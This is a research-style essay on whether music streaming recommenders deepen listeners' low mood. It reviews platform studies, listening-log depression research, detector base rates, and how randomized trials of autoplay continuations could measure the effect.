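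One real user's feed was far more concentrated than anything in the audit. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok document obtained by Bloomberg. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop harmful content from flooding users' feeds, but it withheld the change from 10% of US users, about 15 million people. One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but did not break its rules, while almost 10% broke them.

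That is about 540 videos a day, compared with about 40 for each account in the audit. So real users can see both a higher share of such content and far more of it. But this is a single case that TikTok examined because of how it ended, and it cannot show how common such feeds are or what part the videos played in his death. The feed also lacked the 2021 change, so it may not reflect what TikTok recommends now.

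### What platforms have found about vulnerable users

TikTok withheld the change to find out whether the safer feed was less "sticky", meaning worse at keeping people on the app. According to Stanciuc, the test ran for up to a year. A comparison of this size could have shown a lot about how the recommender affects people, but Stanciuc mentions no measurement of users' moods.

Meta has looked more directly at how users feel. *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (Reuters, 2025; also carried by the Deccan Chronicle) describes an internal study of teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Meta reportedly surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then manually sampled what they had seen over three months.

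Content that focused on bodies or came close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what the 223 most dissatisfied teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Including other sensitive material, such as posts about suffering or risky behaviour, raised the figures to 27% and 13.6%. Meta's existing screening tools, designed to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content.

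This study is better evidence than the TikTok audit in one respect, because it links what real people saw to how they said they felt. However, Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish which caused the other. Unhappy teenagers may have looked for this content, the content may have made them unhappy, or both. The results that Reuters describes also do not separate what Instagram recommended from what the teenagers had searched for or followed.

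*Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes several other internal Meta documents that came out in court. Lanier represented a young woman who sued Meta and Google and won, so her selection of documents is partisan. One exhibit is an undated Meta diagram of a feedback loop. In it, factors such as negative comparison with others and night-time use lower self-esteem. This worsens mental health, which leads to more unhealthy use. The diagram lists adolescents, girls and people with existing mental health problems among those at highest risk.

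In another exhibit, a staff chat from October 2023, a Meta employee wrote that the core algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing" for views and sessions, for teenagers as for everyone else. The chat supports the idea that engagement drove the ranking. The diagram shows that people at Meta took a loop seriously, but it doesn't measure one. It also concerns social media use in general, and most of its links, such as bullying and comparison with others, have no close equivalent in listening to songs.

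### Evidence from music services

No published audit or experiment seems to have tested whether a music recommender moves people towards sadder songs over time. No music service appears to have published findings comparable to Meta's about its own vulnerable users.

The study closest in subject is *Exploring Musical, Lyrical, and Network Dimensions of Music Sharing Among Depression Individuals*, by Wang, Alghamdi and colleagues (2023). They compared songs shared on Twitter by people who said they had been diagnosed with depression with those shared by other users. They conclude that depressed people's choices form an echo chamber, which recommendation algorithms may sustain by suggesting more similar songs.

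Their evidence for an echo chamber comes from playlists that Spotify users created between 2010 and 2017, not from a test of a recommender. They had no information about these users' mental health, so they looked at the songs in each playlist that also appeared in the Twitter data, and called it a "depression playlist" if depressed people had shared more than half of those songs. They then linked playlists that had songs in common and looked for clusters. Depression playlists dominated five of the nine clusters that had more than ten playlists.

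This result is close to circular. The researchers labelled the playlists by the songs in them and then grouped them by the songs they shared, so playlists with the same label would tend to be grouped together. Dividing songs by almost any difference in taste, such as a liking for country music, could produce a similar pattern.

The depressed group's songs were not sadder by the study's own measure. Average valence differed by only 0.002 between the two groups on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.48), and depressed people shared slightly more songs in major keys. People may share different songs from the ones they play alone at night. But even if a recommender reproduced what these users shared, the data give no reason to expect lower valence.

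Some evidence suggests that music recommendations narrow what people hear. *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (2021) mentions a finding from Spotify that algorithm-driven listening is less diverse than listening people choose for themselves. Less diverse listening is not necessarily sadder, since a recommender could narrow someone's listening to cheerful pop. The listener's own choices can also be very narrow, and an evening of recommended ballads may be more varied than one album on repeat.

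*Follow the guides* (2021) uses the listening histories of several thousand people on a major streaming platform and separates songs that an algorithm suggested, songs from playlists by the platform's staff, and songs that users chose themselves. As a first test, researchers could add valence scores to this data to see whether the same person hears sadder music from the algorithm than from their own choices. A difference would not show that the algorithm was the cause, because people may let the service choose at particular times, such as when they are tired.

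The choice of comparison also matters. For films and fan fiction, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, measure amplification by comparing a person's recommendations with their history:

amplification = (share of recommendations with a label / share of history with that label) − 1

If 60% of the break-up listener's past songs were sad and 75% of her recommendations are, amplification is 25%. But suppose only 30% of her songs were sad before she began using recommendations, and the service helped raise this to 60%. The measure would not count that increase, because her history already includes it. Once the sad share levelled off, amplification would be zero even if the service had caused most of the rise.

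How much a recommender could add also depends on how much of the listening it supplies. In the two-week diary study of university students, recommendations supplied roughly a quarter of listening episodes. If recommended songs were sad 20 percentage points more often than songs people chose themselves, they would raise the overall share of sad songs by only about 5 points. The indirect effect could be larger, since people add recommended songs to their own playlists. Recommendations could also make up much more of the listening for someone like the break-up listener. If she puts on one sad album and then lets the service keep playing until she falls asleep, it will choose most of what she hears that evening.

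## What listening data can and cannot reveal about mood

A streaming service that wanted to spot a harmful mood could look for three things in a listener's data: her lasting risk of depression compared with other people's, her present mood, and whether she feels lower than she did a few weeks ago.

The break-up listener shows how lasting risk, present mood and change in mood can differ. She may be less prone to depression than most people, so she would score low on a measure of lasting risk. Her present mood could be low whether she is recovering or getting worse. Somebody else may have had mild depression for years, with a high lasting risk but no worsening. Detecting a harmful mood requires repeated estimates of how the same person feels, but most published research on listening logs compares different people.

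### How software scores a song

Researchers estimate a song's emotional tone from its sound, from the words listeners attach to it, or from its lyrics.

To measure how a song sounds, many researchers have used Spotify's valence and energy scores, which run from 0 to 1. Tracks with high valence sound cheerful, and those with low valence sound sad or angry (Tan, Mavrolampados and colleagues, *Relaxation music for stress alleviation*, 2026). Energy stands in for arousal and reflects features such as loudness and timbre, so death metal scores high and a Bach prelude scores low. Researchers often split both scales in the middle and treat songs that are low on both as sad. According to *Open-Source Intelligence and Music Information Retrieval for Geographic Attribution of Musical Affect* (2026), the major services no longer give these scores to new applications, so new projects have to calculate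 their own from the audio.

The second method uses tags, the short labels that listeners add to songs on sites such as Last.fm, which logs what its users play. In *Tag2Risk*, Surana, Goyal and colleagues (2020) started with about 380,000 tags and kept 1,254 single words that seemed to describe a mood or emotion. A neural network trained on people's ratings of English words gave each tag a valence and an arousal score. The researchers then assigned each tag to the nearest of nine emotions, such as sadness, tenderness or wonder.

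This works well for some words and badly for others. It correctly placed "lonely" and "sorrow" under sadness, but the tags closest to tenderness included "magnificent", "greatest" and "unicorn", and those closest to nostalgia included "famous" and "toasty". A high tenderness score may therefore mean only that other listeners praised the songs.

*Lyrically Speaking* (Chowdary, Singh and colleagues, 2024) analyzed lyrics with a language model trained on songs labeled by emotion. The model classified each song as happy, angry, sad or tender. The study also used software that counts words from fixed lists to measure themes such as blame and self-reference.

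All three methods describe the song, but the listener may feel something else. Tan and colleagues asked 93 people in Finland for music they would use to relax. The music they chose had an average valence of 0.40, compared with 0.48 for a very large sample of general music. One cluster of mellow instrumental pieces averaged just 0.18 for valence and 0.16 for energy, so splitting both scales at the middle would class most of them as sad. Typical tracks included Yiruma's piano piece *River Flows In You* and part of Marconi Union's *Weightless*. Other participants chose loud, energetic music, including a song by the metal band System of a Down.

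People with higher depression scores were more likely to choose relaxation music from the loud, energetic cluster, while people with higher anxiety scores tended to choose it from the mellow instrumental cluster. In this small sample, a detector that flagged quiet, low-valence music could have missed the more depressed people and picked out the more anxious ones.

Personal history makes a song's valence score an even less reliable guide to how the song will affect a listener. *Qualities of music-evoked autobiographical memories are associated with auditory features* describes music as a strong cue for memories of one's own life. If the break-up listener and her former partner danced to a cheerful pop song at a friend's wedding, that song may upset her more than a sad ballad would, despite its high valence score.

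### The Last.fm studies

The best-known attempts to find signs of depression in listening logs all use data from the same 541 Last.fm users. Surana and colleagues recruited them through Last.fm groups on Reddit and Facebook. The users were 25 on average, and 444 were men. Everyone completed the Kessler Psychological Distress Scale (K10), which asks how often a person has felt, for example, hopeless or nervous in the past four weeks. The researchers put the 142 people who scored 29 or more in an "at-risk" group and the 193 who scored below 20 in a "no-risk" group. They left the remaining 206 out of the comparison.

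This is an awkward measure of lasting risk because four bad weeks after a break-up could put someone in the at-risk group, while a person with a long history of depression could score low in a good month.

*Tag2Risk* reports that at-risk users played more music with sad tags. In the clearest comparison, the median sadness score, roughly the sad share of a user's listening, was 0.0117 in the at-risk group and 0.0091 in the no-risk group (p = 0.009). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen at-risk user has a higher sadness score than a randomly chosen no-risk user about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The finding is fairly robust to the choice of method, since sadness differed significantly in 9 of the 12 versions of the analysis, though these versions overlap heavily.

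Surana and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort users into the two groups by their tags. It was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for labeling everyone "no-risk". The study left out people with middling scores, who are the hardest to classify, so the task was easier than a real one. The researchers call this style of listening "highly predictive" of distress, which seems much too strong. They are more careful about its effects, leaving open whether it consoles people or encourages rumination.

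A follow-up study, *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening* (Surana, Goyal and Alluri, 2020), used Spotify's audio scores instead of tags and examined how listening changed from session to session. A new session began whenever a user had played nothing for two hours, and users averaged 292 sessions each over six months.

Averaged over the whole period, the music of the two groups did not differ significantly on any audio measure, including the share of sad songs. The differences were in how people listened:

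| Measure | Correlation with distress |
|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 0.16 |
| Repetition of tracks within a session | 0.16 |
| Total plays | 0.11 |
| Persistence of sad music from one session to the next | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.16 leaves about 97% of the variation in distress unexplained, and one of 0.10 leaves 99%.

The persistence result is the most relevant to a mood loop. People with more distress were slightly more likely to follow one sad session with another, even after the researchers adjusted for how much sad music each person played overall. But this was one of 24 correlations for persistence and variability. Three passed the usual significance threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. The analysis also did not separate songs users chose from songs a service recommended, so a recommender that kept supplying sad songs would make sad listening look persistent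 whatever the listener's mood.

For the same users, Chowdary and colleagues analysed the lyrics of each person's 100 most-played songs. At-risk users played more songs with sad lyrics (p = 0.02) and more with themes of denial, self-reference and blame. Each difference, converted in the same way as the tag result, means that the at-risk user scores higher in 57% or 58% of random pairs. Chowdary and colleagues conclude that, to keep their mood from worsening, listeners should avoid certain ways of using music. Their data cannot support this, because nobody measured whether the songs changed anyone's mood.

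Agreement among tags, sounds and lyrics is weaker support than it appears, because all three analyses used the same 541 people and any quirk of that group would affect them all. The timing also limits the results' use for early detection. The listening histories ran from three months before the questionnaire to three months after it, so about half of the listening came too late to predict the score. Each person answered the questionnaire only once, so the studies did not measure whether anyone got worse.

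### What has followed

Li and Ren (2026), in *How much can music listening habits tell us about mental health?*, set a stricter test for lasting risk. They used a public survey in which 736 people reported their favourite genres, hours of listening and other habits, and rated their own depression from 0 to 10. They trained several kinds of model and tested each one only on people left out of its training data.

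The best model explained 6.8% of the variation in depression ratings and 3.2% of the variation in anxiety ratings. Its typical error for depression was 2.91 points, compared with 3.03 from guessing the average rating for everybody. Training the model on more than about 400 people improved it little, which suggests that a larger sample of the same kind would not help much.

Li and Ren also tried to predict whether people thought that music improved their mental health. The best model was right 74.7% of the time, but 74.5% of people said music helped, so a program that always gave this answer would have done about as well. Only 17 people said that music made their mental health worse, which was too few to model, though they are the people a service would most need to identify.

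The researchers conclude that musical preference is not a usable marker of an individual's mental state. This is convincing for the habits they studied, but they asked each person only once about their usual habits and had no record of individual plays, so changes in a detailed listening log might still reveal more.

Research on present mood needs listening logs and mood ratings from the same moments. *Mood Music* (Jones, Di Cara and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the largest such collections, with over four million plays from 163 students and 7,520 mood ratings made over two weeks. The students requested their Spotify histories under data protection law, according to the University of Bristol. Jones and colleagues suggest that "flags" in listening could identify low mood in real time without asking people how they feel. Their conference abstract gives no figures for how often such a flag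 would be right.

Listening data is probably a weak signal of mood. People choose songs for many reasons besides mood, and in logs of what they play on their phones, their current mood seems to explain very little of how positive the music sounds.

Some newer systems depend on a link between listening and mood that their designers largely assume. *Mapping Emotional Dynamics Through Music Consumption Patterns* describes a method, tested on 14 people, that finds recurring listening habits, assigns an emotion to each, and builds an emotional profile of the user's typical week. If the emotion assigned to a habit comes from the music, the profile describes the music rather than the user's mood. A profile of a typical week is also a poor fit for the break-up listener, because this month is not typical for them.

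*MeloTune* (Xu, 2026) describes an iPhone app that estimates a user's arousal from a track's intensity, then adjusts the estimate using skips, finished songs, favourites, volume and the moods that users report. The app can therefore make different predictions for two people hearing the same track. Xu does not report how accurate these predictions are.

One of Xu's design rules would be useful on any service. Apps on different phones can influence each other's playlists, so when MeloTune estimates its user's mood, it ignores music changes that another phone triggered. A recommender has a similar problem with its own choices. If it queues ten ballads and the break-up listener lets them play, the ballads mainly reflect what the recommender chose. If it counted them as signs of sadness and recommended music to match, it would be responding to its own output.

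Studies with body sensors are still small. *The BEATS Dataset* covers 30 people who wore a wristband for 21 days, but only 262 of its more than 10,000 hours of recordings overlap with listening. It also includes only plays from 12 playlists that the researchers picked to help people relax, reflect or work, so it leaves out any sad music that participants chose for themselves.

The closest research on worsening mood uses phones and wearables, with little or no attention to music. *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder* (Lampe, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from five previously proposed signs of depression: disturbed sleep, low physical activity, changes in heart rate variability, more screen time and social withdrawal. A music log contains almost no information about most of these. Leimhofer and co-authors describe earlier findings on phone and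 wearable data as mixed. They test whether such data improve predictions of daily depressive symptoms beyond a baseline for each person. This is the right comparison, because a model can look accurate merely by learning that some people usually feel worse than others. No study seems to have tested music logs this way.

### Possible warning signs

There is no tested detector, but some signals in a listening log might be informative. Repetition has the best support, although the support is thin. Surana, Goyal and Alluri measured it as the share of plays in a session that go to tracks played at least twice in that session. If the break-up listener plays one ballad three times and seven other songs once each, she scores 3 out of 10, or 0.3. If she plays the same album straight through once every night for a month, she scores zero, although this is closer to what people worry about. A better index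 would count repeats across days and distinguish sad songs from others. Even then, people also replay songs because they have just discovered them, want to learn the words or have a toddler who asks for them.

Long sessions could mean that someone is withdrawing into music. In Li and Ren's model, predicted depression changed little between about two and five hours of listening a day, then rose sharply above roughly six. But 79% of the people in their survey listened while working, and a person with a desk job can easily reach six hours. Logs also include audio other than music, such as the audiobooks and other non-musical tracks that made up 32% of the recorded events in the phone data for *Deep Beats, Deep Thoughts?*.

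Duration may matter more when combined with mood and content. *Music Use for Mood Regulation* (Stewart, Garrido and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with young people prone to depression and found that the outcome depended partly on how often and how long they listened to certain music. It also depended on the message of the lyrics and the listener's mood beforehand, but a listening log does not record that mood.

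Listening at three in the morning might be a sign of disturbed sleep, a recognised symptom of depression, but it might also reflect a night shift or a new baby. Listening logs are a poor measure of sleep because they miss people who lie awake in silence and make those who fall asleep with music playing look awake. The type of music adds less information than one might expect, because slow, low-valence songs are ordinary late at night. *Song audio features are associated with the presence of alcohol references* cites research showing that playlists for sleeping or studying have lower valence and energy than general playlists, and that people prefer quieter, slower music in the evening.

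A drop in the variety of a user's listening is hard to interpret because the recommender may have caused it. As the earlier calculation with finished songs showed, a modest preference can turn into a week of nearly uniform recommendations. *Why Context Matters* (2025) reports that the range of genres in a session also differs with the listening context, so someone who starts a new job and plays the same instrumental playlist every day could appear to have lost interest in other music.

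The same research found that skipping differs with context, and skips are ambiguous even within one context. A listener might skip more when she is irritable, or less when she is too tired to reach for her phone. She also skips songs because she is bored with them or because a friend is in the car. The most promising approach would be to look at which songs she skips. If the break-up listener used to let cheerful songs play and now rejects all of them, she may be in a lower mood, as Friedman and colleagues' experiment on sadness and happy music suggests. But she may also reject cheerful songs on a calm evening when she is trying to read.

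Searches and requests are more direct than plays because the user puts something into words. Spotify lets people create playlists from typed prompts, and a prompt can describe a feeling or purpose that no sequence of plays would reveal. For *Help! I need some music!*, Singh, Vaswani and colleagues (2023) collected 2,788 titles of posts about music from a Reddit forum on depression. Many titles included a purpose, such as relieving anxiety or getting to sleep. When the researchers sorted 150 recommended tracks by the text around them, those linked to unhealthy uses had lower valence.

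This shows that people will describe their reasons for listening, at least anonymously on a forum for people with depression. It is much weaker evidence that a service could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Singh and colleagues assigned the categories from the text and had no record of how anyone felt after listening. In one example they class as unhealthy, a person only mentions having a playlist of depressing music and asks whether others do too. A request for songs to cry to could come from someone in despair, someone who enjoys a good cry, or someone making a playlist for a film night. A spoken request to a shared speaker may come from another member of the household.

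The remaining signal, a departure from the person's own norm, is in principle the most useful. It is the only signal here that directly targets worsening, and it would not flag a lifelong fan of gloomy folk music for playing it. If 30% of the break-up listener's songs are usually sad, but the share rises to 70% and stays there for three weeks, something has probably changed.

A service could be more certain about a listener's mood if her songs reflected many separate choices. If she played twenty songs and fourteen were sad, but all fourteen came from one album, they would reflect only one choice. The service would need many evenings of data to distinguish a real shift from a few albums, and by then the shift might be over or well advanced. It would also need a baseline from before the low mood began, which it would not have for a new user.

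Tastes also shift for reasons unrelated to mood. Marey, Laclau and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning*, used 17 months of listening by 2,000 Deezer users to model how people move among genres. A listener might drift towards sadder music because she has discovered a songwriter she loves. Even if her mood had changed, that would not settle whether the music was bad for her. Kelly and colleagues found a within-person link between negative screen content and depression, but it seemed to run in opposite directions for different people.

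### What a flag would mean

Suppose a service has 1,000 listeners, of whom 100 are in a harmful mood. Its detector flags 70% of the people in a harmful mood (its sensitivity) and does not flag 80% of everyone else (its specificity).

The detector flags 70 of the 100 people in a harmful mood and misses the other 30. It also flags 20% of the 900 people who are not in a harmful mood, which is 180 people. So only 70 of the 250 people it flags, or 28%, are in a harmful mood.

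The detector is right about 790 of the 1,000 people, so a company could truthfully advertise it as 79% accurate. But a detector that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate, because only 100 of the 1,000 have the condition. Li and Ren identified this problem in their own data. Accuracy therefore means little without the base rate, which is the share of people who have the condition.

These invented figures are generous. The 58% result for sad tags in *Tag2Risk* suggests how a real signal might perform. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff that leaves 80% of the no-risk users unflagged would flag only about 29% of the at-risk users.

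| Detector | In a harmful mood, per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 100 | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Same detector, rarer condition | 20 | 14 | 196 | 7% |
| 70% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 100 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| About as informative as sad tags | 100 | 29 | 180 | 14% |

When 100 in 1,000 people are in a harmful mood, picking people at random would be right 10% of the time, so a signal like the sad tags adds very little. In the table, raising specificity from 80% to 95% removes three-quarters of the false alarms, which matters a great deal when most people are fine.

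A service would probably run its detector repeatedly, which creates more false alarms. If errors were independent from week to week, 59% of the listeners who were fine throughout would be flagged at least once within four weeks. In practice, the detector would tend to misjudge the same people, such as a fan of gloomy folk music, who might be flagged every week.

Combining signals should help. Before any flag, the odds that a listener is in a harmful mood are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag from the first detector multiplies these odds by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which gives the 28% above. If a second detector were equally good and made unrelated errors, flags from both would multiply the odds by 3.5 twice, raising the chance of a harmful mood to 58%.

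Errors in listening data are probably related. If someone falls asleep to the same quiet album every night, her log will show repetition, long sessions, late hours, little variety and almost no skips. A system that treated these as five independent warning signs would assign a very high probability to a harmful mood, even though all five come from one harmless bedtime habit.

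## How a platform could test whether its recommendations worsen mood

A service's recommendations have reinforced a listener's low mood if she would have felt better had it played something else. No detector can record how she would have felt, so even a perfect record of her mood would not show whether the recommendations reinforced it.

Suppose the break-up listener starts the evening at 3.0 on a seven-point mood scale. The service queues ballads, and an hour later she is at 3.2. If her usual mix of music would have brought her to 3.6, the ballads left her 0.4 points worse off, even though her mood rose. If the usual mix would have left her at 2.9, the ballads helped by 0.3 points. Even a perfect mood detector would report 3.0 and 3.2 in both cases, so those readings alone can't show whether the ballads helped or hurt.

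effect of the recommendations = mood after these songs − mood on the same evening after other songs

The answer can change with the choice of other songs.

### Why the log cannot fill the gap

A platform can't reliably tell whether sad songs worsen a user's mood by comparing evenings when she heard them with evenings when she did not, because low mood affects both what she plays and how she feels later.

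Suppose songs have no effect on her mood, and she is low on 100 evenings and fine on another 100. Her mood the next day averages 3 after a low evening and 5 after a fine one. She plays mostly sad songs on 70 of the low evenings and 30 of the fine ones. Her next-day mood then averages 3.6 after evenings of mostly sad songs and 4.4 after the others. This gap of 0.8 points arises only because she plays sad songs more often when she is already low.

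A perfect mood detector would help by letting the service compare only evenings that began with the same mood. But other things also affect both what a listener plays and how she feels the next day. If she has to collect her belongings from her former partner's flat tomorrow, she may play ballads tonight and feel awful tomorrow, even if her mood tonight is no lower than usual.

The same doubt applies to a finding from the lockdown study by Feneberg and colleagues. When people had been more stressed than average, listening to music went with lower stress at the next rating. The music may have calmed them, or they may have found time for music when their stress was about to ease anyway.

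*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* uses activity logs, rather than an experiment, to look for causes of mood. The researchers simulated 1,000 users for 30 days and assigned emotions to patterns of behaviour, so that a day with a lot of scrolling and little watching counted as "stressed". An algorithm then searched for causes of the next day's emotion. It assumes that nothing outside the data affects both behaviour and mood, which the researchers concede may not hold for real users. The emotion labels are also based on the same behaviour as the supposed causes, so some of the links result from how the emotions were defined.

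### Randomizing what follows a sad session

A platform can do better because it decides what plays next. A good moment to experiment is when the listener's own choices run out. She has played, say, four sad songs that she picked herself, and autoplay is about to take over. The service then chooses one of three continuations at random:

- more songs like the ones she has just played
- a gradual shift, in which each song is a little warmer or livelier than the last
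- her usual mix, drawn from what she has played over the past year

Half an hour later, the app prompts her to rate how she feels on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. It prompts her again a few days later.

Because the service picks the continuation at random, evenings before a dreaded errand should be about equally common in all three groups, so it does not need to know about the errand or even her mood when the session began.

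The platform has to ask about her mood at the same time whether or not she is still listening. Otherwise, a continuation that drives people away will be missing answers from its unhappiest listeners. The analysis also has to group evenings by the continuation she was assigned. If she skips out of the gradual shift and goes back to ballads, her evening still counts towards the gradual shift, because counting it as a ballad evening would mean that her mood again affects which group it falls in.

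The experimenters could also use the log to measure how many extra sad songs each continuation led people to hear, which is the service's own contribution to the loop. They could check whether people who got more ballads on Monday picked sadder music for themselves on Tuesday.

### Micro-randomized trials

In an ordinary randomized trial, each person gets one randomly chosen treatment and keeps it. A micro-randomized trial randomizes the same person repeatedly, in this case at every sad session. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to design and analyse such trials. *Optimizing an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Microintervention Via a Mobile App* explains that they let researchers see whether an effect depends on the person's state at that moment. For example, more of the same content might be harmful only when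 the person is already miserable.

Randomizing each person repeatedly also produces data quickly. *Refocusing of Attention on Positive Events Using Monitoring-Based Feedback and Microinterventions* describes a planned trial with 35 chronic pain patients. Over 12 weeks, an app will randomize some part of each patient's training at 143 points, for about 5,000 randomizations in all.

No published trial of this kind seems to have varied what a music recommender plays. The closest is a study of stress by Tschenett, Dreisörner and colleagues (2026), *Feasibility and preliminary effects of an individually customizable ecological momentary stress management*. For 35 days, 27 psychology students in Vienna logged stressful events in an app. Each time a student logged one, the app randomly told them either to do a short coping activity or to carry on as usual. For the coping activity, students most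 often chose to listen to a playlist of songs they had picked beforehand as positive or relaxing.

Across 126 events, stress fell from 68 to 42 on a 100-point scale when the app assigned an activity, and from 67 to 54 when it did not. This is a large difference, but several things could have inflated it:

- The students knew which instruction they had received.
- The second rating came 20 minutes after the activity ended in one condition and 20 minutes after the first rating in the other, so stress had longer to fade after an activity. The researchers adjusted for this.
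- The app assigned one activity and one non-activity within each pair of events. A student who noticed this could predict every second instruction and decide whether to log the event at all.

Music was also just one of many options, including breathing exercises and muscle relaxation, so the study cannot isolate its effect. Its results may not apply to people who let a recommender keep playing, because the participants chose their own calming songs. *An ecological momentary music intervention for the reduction of acute stress*, which also used participants' own playlists, suggests that self-chosen music may work better partly because it gives people a feeling of control.

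*Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mindfulness App Intervention for Healthcare Worker Families* reports one such trial, a pilot in which neither brief prompts nor audio exercises had a significant overall effect on stress in the moment.

### Field experiments on feeds

Researchers have run much larger tests on social media, often without the platform's help. Some of these tests use a browser extension to reorder the feed before the user sees it.

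Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran such a test on X with 1,256 people over ten days, leaving feeds unchanged for the first three. A browser extension then moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Participants occasionally used a slider among the posts to rate how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, from 0 to 100. Comparison groups with unaltered feeds saw the slider in equivalent positions.

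People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their sadness 3.7 points lower than the comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 4.4 points higher. Anger followed the same pattern, differing by about 5 points in each direction. Calm and excitement did not change significantly. This is good evidence that ranking can change how sad people feel while they use a service.

The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in a survey after the experiment and concluded that the changes were probably short-lived. But the survey asked people to look back over a week and answer on a five-point scale, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

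Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people for six months. The average effect on a standard well-being questionnaire was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019, so an average effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. But four of the rankings aimed to reduce political polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, so none was mainly meant to improve mood. The rankings also worked only on desktop computers.

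The same study included a question in people's feeds asking whether the platform was making them feel angry, sad or disgusted. It found no effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that it could have missed a shift of half a point on what appears to be a five-point scale. The question received only 2,297 answers in six months. Piccardi and colleagues collected roughly 16,500 emotion surveys in ten days with fewer than a seventh as many participants.

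*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,965 people were assigned to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being. Switching the algorithm on changed people's views on some current political issues, but switching it off did not change them back, seemingly in part because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. The break-up listener may likewise have saved months of recommended ballads to her own playlists, so a music trial that took the recommendations away could find little change even if they had done harm earlier.

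Leaving a platform also changes average mood only a little. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who stayed off Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who stayed off for only the first of those weeks. The six-week group scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. Reordering songs would probably have a smaller average effect, although it could affect some listeners much more.

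Two registered experiments may add to this evidence. *Curating your Feed*, which is due to run until the end of 2027, teaches Instagram users aged 18 to 35 to use two built-in tools for changing their feeds and measures their well-being about six weeks later. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* shows people ten minutes of short videos and then measures their mood. It tests whether people can skip past content they would rather not see, such as weight-loss videos.

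### How many answers a trial needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed in each arm when comparing two groups:

answers per arm = 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

The 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. Suppose mood ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, and the service wants to detect a difference of 0.2 points. It then needs 16 × (1.1 / 0.2)² = 484 answers per arm. In Kinghorn's daily-life data, a 0.2-point drop in mood was associated with music nearly two points more negative.

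The two arms of the experiment need 968 answers in total. If one listener in twenty answers, the service has to randomize about 19,400 sad sessions, which a platform with millions of users could probably do within a day.

The break-up listener's own data could not settle the question soon enough to help her. If she listened four times a day and always answered, comparing two continuations would take 242 days, or about eight months, and comparing all three would take a year. These estimates assume that every session is a sad one. If only one in four were, comparing two continuations would take more than two and a half years.

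Smaller effects need far more data:

| Difference to detect | In standard deviations | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points on the mood scale | 0.18 | 484 |
| 0.1 points on the mood scale | 0.09 | 1,936 |
| As large as the Facebook deactivation effect | 0.060 | 4,444 |
| As large as the Instagram deactivation effect | 0.041 | 9,518 |

Asking about mood before the session as well would reduce these numbers, but the app would have to interrupt people twice. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first would cut 484 to about 310.

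### What pooling assumes

Pooling answers from many listeners produces an average quickly, but the average describes an individual only if people respond alike. If ballads lowered the mood of one listener in five by 0.6 points and raised everybody else's by 0.15, the average effect would be zero. This seems a realistic worry, because the link between negative content and depression varied enormously between people in the year-long screenshot study.

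The service could compare how its recommendations affect different types of listener, such as people who tend to ruminate and people who do not. If the two groups are equally large, detecting a 0.2-point difference between the effects on them takes 3,872 answers, four times the 968 needed to detect an overall effect of that size.

It could also estimate the effect for one person by combining her own results with everyone else's, which statisticians call partial pooling:

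her estimate = w × her own result + (1 − w) × the average result

w = V / (V + s²)

*V* is the variance of the true effects across listeners, and *s* is the standard error of her own result. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, *V* is 0.04. After 20 sessions in each of two arms, *s*² is 2 × 1.1² / 20 = 0.121, so *w* is about 0.25. Suppose her mood was 0.6 points lower after more ballads than after her usual mix, and the average listener's was 0.1 points lower. The estimated effect for her is then a drop of about 0.22 points. This is closer to the average listener's result than to her own, which is reasonable because her result is noisy after so few sessions.

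This works only if she resembles the people whose data produced the average and her response to ballads stays about the same over the 40 sessions. Both assumptions are doubtful for someone in the worst month of her year. Most people who play four sad songs in a row are probably not in a harmful mood, so the average would come mainly from people who are fine.

### Who answers, and what asking does to them

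McFerran, Krause and Osborne (2025), in *Exploring the feasibility of collecting music and wellbeing data*, had sixteen students use an app that questioned them when they started listening to music, then again 5 and 20 minutes later. The number of answers fell from 263 at the start to 163 after 5 minutes and 47 after 20, though some of the students had stopped listening by then.

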